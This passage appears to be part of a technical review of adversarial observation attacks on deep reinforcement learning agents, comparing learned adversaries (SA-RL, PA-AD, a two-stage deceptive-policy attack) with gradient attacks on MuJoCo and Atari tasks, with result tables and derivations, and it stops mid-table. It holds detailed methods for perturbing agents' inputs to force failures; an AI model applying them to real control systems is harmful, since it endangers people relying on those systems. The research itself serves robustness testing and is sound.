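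The adversary may show the agent any of the four cells next to its true position. Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary on the decision process from the lemma, with γ = 0.9 for both the agent and the adversary. The trained adversary repeatedly leads the agent into a trap, and the agent never reaches the target. The paper gives the agent's return as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted total. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 at every step would sum to −10.

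The agent reads each false position correctly and takes the right action for it, but that action is wrong for the cell it is actually in. Making the policy less sensitive to its input only partly helps, because neighbouring cells can require different actions. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar limit on Hopper with SA-PPO, which penalises changes of action within B(s). No penalty strength made SA-PPO agents as robust as the best agents trained against a learned adversary, and the strongest penalty lowered the return without an attack to 1,436.

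Memory helped more in the gridworld. With the adversary fixed, the agent's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must infer the true state from its history. A standard solver found a policy with eight memory states that earned a nearly perfect return. This result holds against the original adversary, but a new one trained against the improved policy might still do harm.

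### The 2021 case for learning

In MuJoCo, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train adversaries against agents trained with either ordinary PPO or SA-PPO. Each result averages 50 episodes, at the limits given earlier for these tasks. To avoid testing an unusually fragile or robust agent, they trained 21 agents per method and task and chose the one with median robustness under four other attacks.

| Task | Victim | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
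|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
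| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

SA-RL produced the lowest return in every row. In the HalfCheetah and Ant episodes that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, Robust Sarsa made the PPO agents stop, which left a small positive return, while SA-RL made them move backwards. Moving backwards for a whole episode takes many consistent errors, as one would expect from an attacker that plans.

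The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks. On Walker2d, the PPO agent's returns under the two attacks differ by 250 points, only about twice the standard error of that difference. SA-RL also had more attempts. Each of its figures is the lowest from 100 to 200 trained adversaries, compared with 30 value networks for Robust Sarsa. The extra attempts could explain a small gap, but probably not the gaps of more than 1,100 points on HalfCheetah and Ant.

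The full results cover 28 victims, from seven training methods on four tasks. SA-RL gave the lowest return for 23 of them and Robust Sarsa for the other five. One of those five, a Walker2d agent with an LSTM and two kinds of robust training, scored 3,663 under SA-RL and 3,239 under Robust Sarsa. Unless sampling error explains the difference, the trained adversary was not optimal against that agent. It was also not optimal against the ordinary PPO agent on Ant, whose return Sun and colleagues later reduced further, to −2,580, with a hybrid attack.

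### Trained adversaries in 2025 and 2026

A much larger comparison gives less reason to prefer SA-RL. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested agents from eight robust training methods on three MuJoCo tasks. They trained 600 SA-RL adversaries against each agent, along with 432 Robust Sarsa value networks and 1,296 adversaries using PA-AD, the hybrid attack of Sun and colleagues. They ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the returns). The table counts how often each attack method gave the lowest return.

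| Task | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Hopper | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 3 |

SA-RL and Robust Sarsa came within 2% of each other for 9 of the 24 agents. When they differed widely, SA-RL tended to have the larger advantage. One Walker2d agent kept a reward of 4,858 under Robust Sarsa and 3,866 under SA-RL, a gap of 993 before rounding. The largest gap in favour of Robust Sarsa was 441, also on Walker2d. A tester who ran only the method that more often found the stronger attack would have badly overestimated the robustness of some agents.

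Robust Sarsa did well even though the selection of agents worked against it. Andam and colleagues first tried 40 Robust Sarsa attacks on their candidate agents and discarded those that did poorly, so the remaining agents had already shown some resistance to that method. Heavier tuning may explain part of the change since 2021, because Robust Sarsa now had 432 attempts instead of 30. The choice of victims may matter too. All 24 had robust training, so the comparison does not overturn the large advantage that SA-RL had on undefended HalfCheetah and Ant agents. (The same paper corrects the constant C in the bound behind MAD. It should be 2 max |R| / (1 − γ)², which is 20,000 instead of 19,802 in the earlier example.)

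Other recent work on continuous control still computes attacks from gradients. The experiments in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use a SAC agent on HalfCheetah and a variant of FGSM that follows a critic's gradient, much as MinQ does.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) discusses a difficulty with using learned adversaries to train SAC and other off-policy agents, which learn from stored experience collected by earlier versions of their policy. The adversary learns from the behaviour of a fixed agent, but the agent keeps changing during training. A tester who attacks a finished agent avoids this difficulty because the agent no longer changes. Old experience therefore remains valid, and the tester can train the adversary with either PPO or an off-policy algorithm.

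All the MuJoCo adversaries described here output between 11 and 111 numbers per step. On Atari, where the adversary must output a whole image, a DQN agent attacked with SA-RL still averaged 20 out of 21 at Pong.

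## Why training an adversary stalls on image observations

The Pong result fits a 2021 argument by Qiaoben and colleagues that a learning-based attack in Atari has to learn a mapping over states and actions with more than 6,000 dimensions, which is "intractable to solve in general". The figure is consistent with a single 84-by-84 screen, which has 7,056 pixels. Qiaoben and colleagues did not test the claim, since they left learning-based attacks out of their Atari experiments as inefficient and ran SA-RL only in MuJoCo. The evidence for it comes mainly from Sun and colleagues' Atari experiments.

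### Large inputs and large outputs

Reinforcement learning can work with large observations, since the Atari victims learned to play well from the same images that the adversary receives. But a victim chooses one of at most 18 actions for each image, whereas SA-RL's adversary has to produce another image, with a separate number for every pixel.

The network grows with the number of outputs. Sun and colleagues' A2C victims have a 512-unit layer before the output. Connecting those units to 18 actions takes 9,216 weights, while connecting them to the 28,224 pixels of four stacked frames takes about 14.5 million. The number of possible perturbations grows much faster than the network. If the adversary could only raise or lower each pixel of one frame by the full ε, as FGSM does, it would have 2 to the power 7,056 perturbations to choose from, a number with 2,125 digits.

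Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already identified the size of this action space as the main difficulty. DQN cannot train such an adversary directly because it needs one output for every possible action. They instead used DDPG, whose policy network outputs a single perturbation rather than a probability for each possible one.

They also derived an equation that shows how redundant most of these choices are. For a victim that always takes the same action on the same input, the adversary's Q-value for showing ŝ in state s is

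Q_adversary(s, ŝ) = −Q_victim(s, π(ŝ))

where Q_victim is the victim's expected return if the attack continues. The false observation ŝ matters only through the action π(ŝ) that it causes. Pong has six actions, so in any one state all those perturbations have at most six different values between them. A black-box adversary has to find out by trial and error which perturbations cause which action, although anyone with the victim's parameters could compute this.

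### Noise in the gradient estimate

The policy-gradient update in the previous section multiplies A, which measures how much better than expected an outcome was, by ∇ log ν(Δ | s). Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to the harm scores of per-step attacks. The gradient's size depends on the number of outputs.

Suppose the adversary draws each of its d outputs from a normal distribution with its own mean μᵢ and a shared standard deviation σ. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to μᵢ is

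(Δᵢ − μᵢ) / σ²

which is the formula that *Matrix Low-Rank Approximation For Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives for a single output. The difference Δᵢ − μᵢ has variance σ², so each derivative has an expected square of 1/σ². Adding up all d of them gives an expected squared norm of d/σ².

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that the corresponding quantity for a policy that chooses from a list of actions with softmax probabilities p(a) is 1 − Σₐ p(a)². This is 0.94 for 18 equally likely actions and stays below 1 however long the list is, whereas the figure for normally distributed outputs grows without limit. The two figures refer to different parameters, so their ratio does not measure relative difficulty.

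A large score would do no harm if the useful part of the gradient grew with it. A simplified case shows that it does not. Let the harm be a linear function g·Δ of the perturbation, and let A be exactly the harm above average. If z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, then Δ − μ = σz, and the estimate from one sample is

(g·z) z

A single-sample gradient estimate has the correct gradient, g, as its average. Its expected squared norm is (d + 2)‖g‖², where d is the number of observation dimensions, so its variance is (d + 1)‖g‖². The adversary must therefore average d + 1 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. That takes 12 samples for Hopper, 7,057 for one Atari frame and 28,225 for four.

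Optimising without gradients generally takes more queries as the number of inputs grows. A linear function of d inputs has d unknown weights and an unknown constant, so an attacker who can only observe its output needs d + 1 queries to determine it. A backward pass through the victim gives all d weights at once. Without one, the attacker can use fewer queries only if they already know something about the weights, such as that most are zero.

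Real training is harder than the linear case because the outcome of a Pong rally also depends on many other perturbations and on chance. If these add variance τ² to A, they add τ²d/σ² to the variance of the estimate. A small σ makes this worse. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the variance goes to infinity as a normally distributed policy becomes deterministic. Raising σ far above ε helps little, because clipping then cuts nearly every perturbation back to ±ε.

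Better estimators can remove some of the noise. In *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) give each output its own baseline, which predicts the return from the state and all the other outputs. Subtracting it removes the other outputs' influence from the estimate. They report that the method scales to a synthetic task with 2,000 outputs. In the linear case above, perfect baselines would reduce the variance from (d + 1)‖g‖² to 2‖g‖², which no longer depends on d. But perfect baselines require knowing how every pixel affects the return, which is what the adversary is trying to learn.

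DDPG trains a critic to rate perturbations and follows the critic's gradient instead of using the score, so the d/σ² formula does not apply to it. The critic still has to learn from experience how changes to the pixels affect the adversary's return, so the problem moves from the policy to the critic.

### Starting at the level of random noise

An untrained adversary has no information about the victim's gradient, and Sun and colleagues observed that SA-RL at first behaves much like a random attacker. How much it then has to learn depends on the size of the observation.

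The earlier Pong example gave every input the same weight in the victim's output, which made FGSM 168 times as effective as random noise. If the weights are instead independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation v, FGSM moves the output by about εdv√(2/π), and changes of ε with random signs move it by about εv√d. The ratio is

√(2d/π)

| Observation | d | FGSM's effect relative to random noise |
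|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 2.6 |
| Atari, one frame | 7,056 | 67 |
| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | 134 |

When a few pixels dominate the gradient, the ratio is smaller than the formula predicts.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an agent that played Pong from 42-by-42 images, for which the formula gives a ratio of 34. They found FGSM to be orders of magnitude more effective than random noise. As a rough check on the formula, this suggests that the real advantage was at least as large as the idealised one.

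An adversary starts with more than a third of FGSM's effect on the victim's output on Hopper, but less than 1% on a stack of four Atari frames. If 55% of its signs on the Atari frames matched the gradient's, independently of the weights' sizes, it would have 10% of FGSM's effect, or 13 times that of noise. But the adversary learns only from rewards, and a small improvement in the signs may not change them.

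A DQN victim makes this problem worse because it always takes its top-ranked action. In the earlier example, random noise typically shifted the best action's lead by only a hundredth of its size. Nearly every perturbation an untrained adversary tries would leave the action unchanged, so the adversary's reward would not depend on which perturbation it chose. The joint forces of a MuJoCo victim, by contrast, change slightly with any change in the input. Noise alone lowered the PPO agent's return on Hopper by about a third, so an adversary has differences in reward to learn from at the start of training.

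### The test in Atari

Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL adversaries for 5 million frames against DQN victims in seven Atari games and for 10 million frames against A2C victims in six. They used ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm that rescales its updates using an approximation of the curvature. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes, with one-step MinBest for comparison.

| Game and victim | ε | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | MinBest |
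|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 53 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −10 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 17,012 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 | 3,820 |
| Alien, DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 1,693 | 819 |
| Tutankham, DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 202 | 30 |
| Breakout, A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 353 | 86 |
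| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −4 |
| Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,661 | 1,062 |
| Tutankham, A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 260 | 139 |
| RoadRunner, A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 36,550 | 9,198 |

The victim's return was lower under SA-RL than under noise in six rows, the same in four and higher in three. SA-RL's best result relative to noise was on Tutankham with a DQN victim, where it lowered the return by a further 9%. That gap is too large to come from episode sampling, so this adversary had probably learned something. MinBest did far more damage than SA-RL in every row, so harmful perturbations existed within the same limits. A hybrid attack also did far more damage than SA-RL with the same algorithm and number of training steps.

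The A2C victims in the table sample their actions from the network's output probabilities, so even a slight change in the input slightly changes how often they take each action. This gives an adversary something to learn from, at least in principle. SA-RL still did no better against them than against DQN victims, so the flat reward of a DQN victim cannot be the only obstacle. Noisy gradient estimates could explain both sets of results.

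The test covers only one training algorithm and one training length per type of victim, and it comes from a paper proposing a rival attack. The choice of settings may be a more serious limitation. For their Atari adversaries, Sun and colleagues list a single learning rate for each type of victim. On Walker2d, where the adversary has only 17 outputs, they tried 216 combinations of settings for SA-RL. Only one reduced the victim's return to between 1,000 and 2,000, while most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the unattacked return. An adversary trained with one arbitrary combination would probably have failed on Walker2d too.

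A less-noticed result from the same paper shows SA-RL making some progress on images. On BankHeist, an ordinary A2C agent scored 1,228 without an attack. The perturbation limits were mostly larger than in the main test:

- At ε = 1/255, the return was 1,223 under noise, 1,132 under SA-RL and 972 under MinBest.
- At ε = 3/255, it was 1,064 under noise, 928 under SA-RL and 697 under MinBest.

These averages come from 50 episodes, but the gaps between SA-RL and noise are several times their standard errors. SA-RL no longer matched random noise, but it remained weaker than the gradient attack. A larger limit makes random perturbations more likely to change the victim's behaviour, which may have given the adversary more to learn from. The result comes from a single game, so the game itself may also be the reason.

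### Pong with a small output

Russo and Proutiere trained a successful black-box adversary in Pong by making its task much smaller. They extracted four numbers from each image: the height of each paddle and the two coordinates of the ball. The adversary could change one of the four by one pixel, for example by making a paddle appear slightly higher, and the victim then received an image altered to match. The adversary had so few choices that DQN could train it. After 500 episodes, the victim's score had fallen from the maximum to near the minimum.

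The result shows that an adversary can learn to attack an agent that sees images when the adversary's output is small. It does not isolate the effect of output size, because the adversary's input was also reduced to four numbers and the perturbations were of a different kind. Moving a bright object by one pixel changes a few pixels by more than the ℓ∞ limit in Sun and colleagues' test would allow. The method also requires knowing which features matter. These are easy to name in Pong, but Sun and colleagues note that they can be hard to obtain in many real applications.

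A tester could reduce the number of outputs without expert knowledge by making all pixels in a block change together. With blocks of 12 by 12 pixels, an 84-by-84 frame needs only 49 outputs, but the attack is weaker. Under the same idealised model of the gradient, the best block perturbation moves the victim's output 5.6 times as far as noise, compared with 67 times for FGSM on single pixels. The gap would be smaller if neighbouring pixels had similar gradients, but an adversary with few outputs cannot reproduce the fine pattern that makes gradient attacks on images effective.

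### A failure with two state dimensions

If the number of outputs fully explained the stall, SA-RL should succeed whenever observations are small. Sun and colleagues tried SA-RL on two small control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and observes four numbers, SA-RL converged more slowly than their hybrid attack but reached the same attack strength.

The result was different in MountainCar, where the agent has to rock an underpowered car back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The agent observes two numbers, position and velocity, and loses one point per step until it reaches the top, with a minimum return of −200. SA-RL reduced a DQN victim's return only to −128. The hybrid attack reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of training steps, which shows that much stronger perturbations were available.

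Sun and colleagues blame exploration in MountainCar, where the adversary has only two outputs and its gradient estimate is therefore not very noisy. The rewards are relatively sparse. Every step carries the same penalty until the car reaches the top, so the adversary cannot tell from the rewards during an episode whether a perturbation has set the victim back. It learns this only from when the car arrives. To keep the car in the valley for good, the adversary has to disturb the car's rocking repeatedly, and random perturbations may seldom do this for long enough to reveal how much it could gain.

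Russo and Proutiere had tested a remedy in the same game. They trained an adversary with DDPG and, in some steps, mixed the victim's gradient with the random exploration noise. The gradient pointed towards perturbations that made the victim's least likely action more likely, and they gave it more weight when the victim strongly preferred its best action. The table shows average returns over 500 episodes at ε = 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm.

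| Attack on MountainCar | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| None | −103.4 |
| One-step gradient attack | −134.6 |
| Learned, with uniform exploration noise | −163.2 |
| Learned, with gradient-guided exploration | −173.6 |

Better exploration lowered the return by a further ten points, although Russo and Proutiere warn that the gain depends heavily on the settings. Even their version without gradients did well, so black-box learning can work in MountainCar, despite the −128 that Sun and colleagues measured. The two experiments used different victims and training algorithms, and perhaps different perturbation limits.

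Exploration gets harder as the adversary's output grows. A random perturbation to a small observation has a fair chance of pointing roughly in a useful direction, but random changes to an image mostly cancel out, so the adversary rarely causes the victim to make the mistakes it needs to learn from. It succeeds even less often when the task requires several mistakes in a row.

### Training through the victim's gradients

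A network can learn to output a perturbation for every pixel when the victim's gradients are available. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, showed this in Pong. They wanted to make trained DQN agents pursue a different goal, hitting the ball into the middle fifth of the opponent's side of the screen. Each hit there earned a reward of 1, whether or not it won the point.

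They placed a perturbation network in front of the frozen victim and trained the pair as if it were a single DQN agent:

1. The perturbation network receives the four stacked frames and outputs 28,224 numbers.
2. A fixed layer shrinks this perturbation to an ℓ2 length of at most 2.82. The code adds it to the frames and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.
3. The frozen victim turns the altered frames into six Q-values.
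4. The usual DQN loss compares the Q-value of the chosen action with the new reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
5. A backward pass carries the error through the victim to the perturbation network, and the update changes only the perturbation network.

The backward pass gives a derivative for each of the 28,224 outputs, so training does not rely on rewards alone to identify which pixels matter. Exploration is also easier, because the pair explores like an ordinary DQN agent, by taking random actions from the six available in the game, whereas an SA-RL adversary tries random perturbations, most of which change nothing.

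Tretschk and colleagues trained one perturbation network for each of eight victims. The victims hit the middle region about 100 times in 40,000 frames without an attack, but under attack they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so. The researchers also tried a hybrid attack, which used a separate DQN agent to choose an action and FGSM to try to make the victim take it. The hybrid did about as well as the perturbation networks against five of the victims, but worse against the three that had trained for longest.

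This success does not transfer directly to Sun and colleagues' setting. In Sun and colleagues' Pong test with a DQN victim, changing every pixel by the full 0.0002 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.034. Tretschk and colleagues allowed perturbations 84 times as long, which they describe as visible but not enough to interfere with a human player. In a separate test, the number of hits rose as they increased the limit from 0 to 0.28, but 0.28 is still eight times Sun and colleagues' limit. Above 2.82 the results varied more, and Tretschk and colleagues suspect that training became unstable. Their adversary also had a goal other than the lowest possible return.

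Russo and Proutiere derived a related update for adversaries that minimise the return of a victim with continuous actions. The critic rates the victim's action instead of the perturbation, and the chain rule carries the critic's gradient back through the victim to the adversary. For a robot with eight joint forces, the critic needs to learn how eight numbers affect the return, regardless of how many numbers the robot observes.

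### How far "intractable" is justified

None of these papers proves that training an adversary on images is computationally hard. Qiaoben and colleagues use "intractable" loosely. They also apply it to the general problem of minimising a victim's return, because the attacker has to work out how the environment responds. The attacker faces that difficulty with observations of any size, and SA-RL often works well despite it in MuJoCo.

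The claim that training an adversary stalls on image observations has reasonable support as a practical statement about black-box training with one output per pixel. The best evidence is that SA-RL did about as much damage as random noise in 13 combinations of game and victim, at perturbation limits where a single gradient step did great damage. This is expected, given the noisy gradient estimates and the weak starting point. But the claim is too strong for adversaries trained through the victim's gradients, since Tretschk and colleagues' networks learned 28,224 outputs at a generous perturbation limit.

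The theory also predicts that the adversary will learn slowly rather than not at all. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL for 5 million steps on Ant, which has 111 outputs. If the number of steps needed grew in proportion to the number of outputs, an adversary would need about 320 million steps when each observation is one Atari frame and 1.3 billion when it is four. These are rough extrapolations from one task to very different ones, and sparse rewards or a tighter ε could push the true figures much higher. Even so, the estimates are large enough to explain why training for 5 or 10 million frames achieved so little. Researchers could test this directly by training SA-RL on the same game at several image sizes, retuning its settings at each size, and measuring how the number of steps needed grows.

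## Learning a small decision and computing the rest

An adversary that outputs a whole image has to learn both which mistake the victim should make next and which pixels will cause it. An attacker has to learn the choice of mistake from experience because it depends on how the game unfolds. But the pixels depend only on the victim's network, so an attacker with its parameters can compute them in a few gradient passes. Hybrid attacks therefore train a policy to choose the mistake and use FGSM or PGD to compute the pixels. Against a DQN victim in Pong, this reduces the learned output from 28,224 numbers to one choice out of six.

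### The director and the actor

Sun and colleagues named their hybrid PA-AD, for policy adversarial actor director. Showing the victim ŝ in place of s changes its action probabilities in s from π(· | s) to π(· | ŝ), and the environment responds only to the action that results. PA-AD therefore searches over changes to the probabilities. A trained policy, the director, reads the true observation and decides which way to push them. The actor finds a perturbation within the limit that has this effect. (It is a gradient routine and has nothing to do with the actor in A2C.)

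What the director outputs depends on how the victim picks its actions. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, as DQN does, the director names a target action â. The actor looks for the ŝ in B(s) that maximises

π(â | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ)

where the maximum is over all actions other than â. For DQN, π is the softmax of the Q-values. The victim takes the target action whenever the result is positive.

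If the victim draws its action at random from its probabilities, the director outputs a direction d with one number per action. The numbers add up to zero, because a rise in one probability requires a fall in others. With |A| actions the director is therefore free to choose |A| − 1 numbers, which is 5 in Pong and at most 17 in any Atari game. The actor looks for the ŝ in B(s) that maximises

‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖

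among those for which the change in probabilities points exactly along d. Take a victim with probabilities of 0.7 for up, 0.2 for staying and 0.1 for down. The direction (−1, 0, 1) means moving probability from up to down and leaving the rest alone. If ε allows a shift of 0.2, the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

For continuous actions, the director outputs a target action â, and the actor minimises the distance ‖π(ŝ) − â‖ between the victim's action and this target. On Ant, the director outputs 8 joint forces, whereas SA-RL outputs 111 changes to the observation.

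The director trains in the same loop as an SA-RL adversary, with the same reward. Because the actor runs at every training step, the director learns from what the victim actually does, including when the actor fails.

### One Pong step

Suppose PA-AD attacks a DQN victim in Pong at ε = 0.0002. The ball is coming in high, and the victim is about to move its paddle up. The numbers are invented.

1. The director reads the four frames, gives each of the six actions a probability and draws "down".
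2. A forward pass through the victim gives a Q-value of 0.50 for up and 0.30 for down.
3. A backward pass gives the derivative of the gap between down and up with respect to all 28,224 inputs. Say that each derivative has magnitude 0.04.
4. FGSM changes every input by 0.0002 in the direction that favours down. This gains 0.0002 × 0.04 × 28,224, or about 0.23, and turns a deficit of 0.20 into a lead of 0.03.
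5. The victim moves down. Nobody has won a point yet, so the reward is 0. The code stores the frames, the choice "down", the reward and the next frames.

When the ball later passes the paddle, the victim receives a reward of −1 and the director receives 1. After many such rallies, the director's critic assigns a high value to states in which the paddle is low and the ball is high, so "down" becomes more likely in step 1 even though it earns no immediate reward.

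MinBest could waste the same step. Pong has two actions that move the paddle up, one with the fire button pressed and one without, and making one less likely may only switch the victim to the other. A director can learn from the rewards that this switch doesn't help the attack.

### The optimality theorem and its relaxation

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, paired with an exact actor, is an optimal adversary. If the victim is a DQN, an optimal adversary makes it take some action in each state, so some perturbation within the limit must cause that action. The director can choose that action, and an exact actor will find a perturbation that causes it. Many other perturbations may cause the same action, but ignoring them doesn't weaken the attack.

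When the victim's policy is stochastic, attacks can differ in how far they shift its action probabilities as well as in which direction. Moving the probabilities in one state along a straight line makes the victim's value rise all the way, fall all the way or stay constant. If a short push lowers the value, a longer push in the same direction therefore lowers it further. This means that some optimal adversary always pushes as far as ε allows, so the director only has to search over directions.

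The actor cannot easily enforce an exact direction, so Sun and colleagues replace the constraint with a second term. The actor maximises

‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖ + λ cos(π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s), d)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the actual change and the requested one, and equals 1 when they line up. The theorem does not cover this version, which can trade distance for accuracy. With λ = 1, a push of length 0.001 in exactly the right direction scores 1.001, while a push of length 0.2 with a cosine of 0.7 scores only 0.9. A solver that found the true maximum might therefore choose perturbations too weak to matter. FGSM avoids this in practice because it always moves every input by the full ε. It does need a small random displacement to start from, as with MAD, because the angle is undefined at ŝ = s.

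The relaxation seems to do little harm. When Sun and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 5, the attacked return in Pong stayed between −20 and −18. In a two-state example where each method could alter the action probabilities directly, PA-AD with the relaxed objective found the lowest value, but MinBest, MaxWorst and MAD did not.

Training is a more serious source of error. The theorem describes the best director, which deep reinforcement learning may not find. One-step FGSM can also miss a perturbation that exists, and the director then learns to avoid a target that a better solver could have reached.

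### PA-AD in Atari

The table compares PA-AD with the lowest return produced by any of four per-step attacks: MinBest, MinBest with momentum, MAD and, for DQN victims, MinQ. The perturbation limits are the same as in the earlier SA-RL test, where SA-RL did about as much damage as noise.

| Game and victim | No attack | Best per-step attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, DQN | 96 | 52 | 19 |
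| Pong, DQN | 21 | −14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 46,278 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 10,650 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| Alien, DQN | 1,623 | 775 | 256 |
| Tutankham, DQN | 227 | 26 | 0 |
| Breakout, A2C | 356 | 74 | 44 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 1,752 | 46 | 4 |
| Pong, A2C | 20 | −11 | −13 |
| Alien, A2C | 1,615 | 940 | 507 |
| Tutankham, A2C | 258 | 134 | 71 |
| RoadRunner, A2C | 34,367 | 5,410 | 2,773 |

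PA-AD produced the lowest return in every row, although the gap on Seaquest with a DQN victim is within sampling error. It used a single FGSM step per frame, whereas every per-step attack except plain MinBest used ten iterations. Its advantage therefore comes from better targets rather than more gradient computation.

It is less clear how much of the attack's effect comes from the director's planning. An untrained director picks actions more or less at random, and a victim that followed them would lose nearly every point in Pong. A score of −21 therefore shows that the actor can control the victim at ε = 0.0002, but it is weak evidence that the director has learned anything. Sun and colleagues saw a large drop in the victim's return on Ant at the very start of the director's training. Running the Atari attack with an untrained director would separate the actor's effect from the effect of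 planning, but they report no such test.

### Training the target policy first

Qiaoben and colleagues separate learning and computing more completely. Their two-stage attack first trains a "deceptive policy", written π⁻, which plays the game itself with the reward reversed and so learns to lose as badly as possible:

π⁻ = the policy π that minimises R(π)

where R(π) is the expected return. The victim plays no part in this stage. In the second stage, the attacker runs the victim and perturbs each observation so that the victim imitates the deceptive policy. The perturbed observation is the ŝ in B(s) that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

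D(ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) log [ π(a | ŝ) / π⁻(a | s) ]

The deceptive policy reads the true observation s, while the victim reads ŝ. Qiaoben and colleagues minimise D with PGD. For a limit in the ℓ2 norm, each step is

ŝₖ₊₁ = ŝₖ − ε′√d ∇D(ŝₖ) / ‖∇D(ŝₖ)‖₂

where ε′ sets the step size and d is the number of inputs.

In Pong, the deceptive policy would learn to keep its paddle away from the ball. At each frame, the attacker would compute this policy's action probabilities and then search for pixel changes that give the victim similar probabilities.

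MinQ and Robust Sarsa rest on the pessimistic assumption that the victim will later do about as well as it would without an attack. Qiaoben and colleagues replace this with what they call the optimistic assumption, that the attacked victim will do about as badly as the deceptive policy. In the two-decision game from the section on per-step attacks, the deceptive policy goes on to state 2 to collect the −10. The method therefore finds the optimal attack, which leaves the victim alone in state 1 and flips its action in state 2.

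### The performance bound

Qiaoben and colleagues bound the return of the attacked victim, R(π_h), by

R(π⁻) + α + Cβ₁/(1 − γ) + 2γC√(β₀/2)/(1 − γ)²

Here R(π⁻) is the lowest return any policy can have, and α is how far the trained deceptive policy's return is above it. β₀ is the largest value of D in any state, and β₁ is the largest relative difference between the two policies' probabilities for any action. C measures how much more return the attacked victim's actions lead to than the deceptive policy's, in the state where this difference is largest.

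The formula accounts for both ways the attack can fail. The deceptive policy may not be bad enough, or the victim may not follow it closely enough. The guarantee it gives is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800, so the bound is useful only if the victim matches the deceptive policy almost perfectly in every state.

The β₁ term causes a further difficulty. In the states it visits, an exact worst policy never takes an action that leads to a higher return. If the attacked victim has the slightest chance of taking such an action, β₁ is infinite. If it has none, it already has the lowest return and needs no bound. (For a deceptive policy that is only close to the worst, the published proof also needs a correction. In the β₁ term, C should be the average absolute advantage of the deceptive policy's own actions, where an action's advantage is its extra return over that policy's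 average.)

Qiaoben and colleagues conclude from the bound that their attack is stronger than any given suboptimal rival "under an appropriate noise level". For this, β₁ must be small, which usually requires a large ε.

### The two-stage attack in Atari

The table shows DQN victims' average returns over five episodes, using the limits listed earlier for these games. The first row shows the best of the six per-step variants that Qiaoben and colleagues ran.

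| Attack | Qbert | Pong | SpaceInvaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best per-step attack | 157.5 | −21.0 | 79.5 | 134.2 |
| Two-stage, FGSM | 193.8 | −21.0 | 47.0 | 308.0 |
| Two-stage, ten-step PGD | 13.8 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The attack reached or nearly reached the lowest possible return in all four games with PGD, but with FGSM it did no better than the per-step attacks on Qbert and worse on BeamRider. Pushing a victim towards one particular action is harder than pushing it away from the action it would otherwise take, so a stronger solver helps more here. The A2C results on Qbert complicate this explanation, because the attack lowered the return to 47 with FGSM but only to 301 with PGD.

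The two-stage attack also gave the lowest or joint-lowest return in all eight comparisons on A2C and PPO victims, but some gaps were tiny. On SpaceInvaders, a PPO victim scored 166 under the two-stage attack and 172 under MAD, with standard deviations above 30.

### Both hybrids against SA-RL

Neither paper tests the other's attack, and later work does not appear to compare the two directly. Both papers include SA-RL in MuJoCo, against PPO victims released by Zhang's group, so the two attacks can be roughly compared indirectly. Each pair of columns comes from one paper.

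| Task | SA-RL, in Sun and colleagues' test | PA-AD | SA-RL, in Qiaoben and colleagues' test | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 160 | 637 | 112 |
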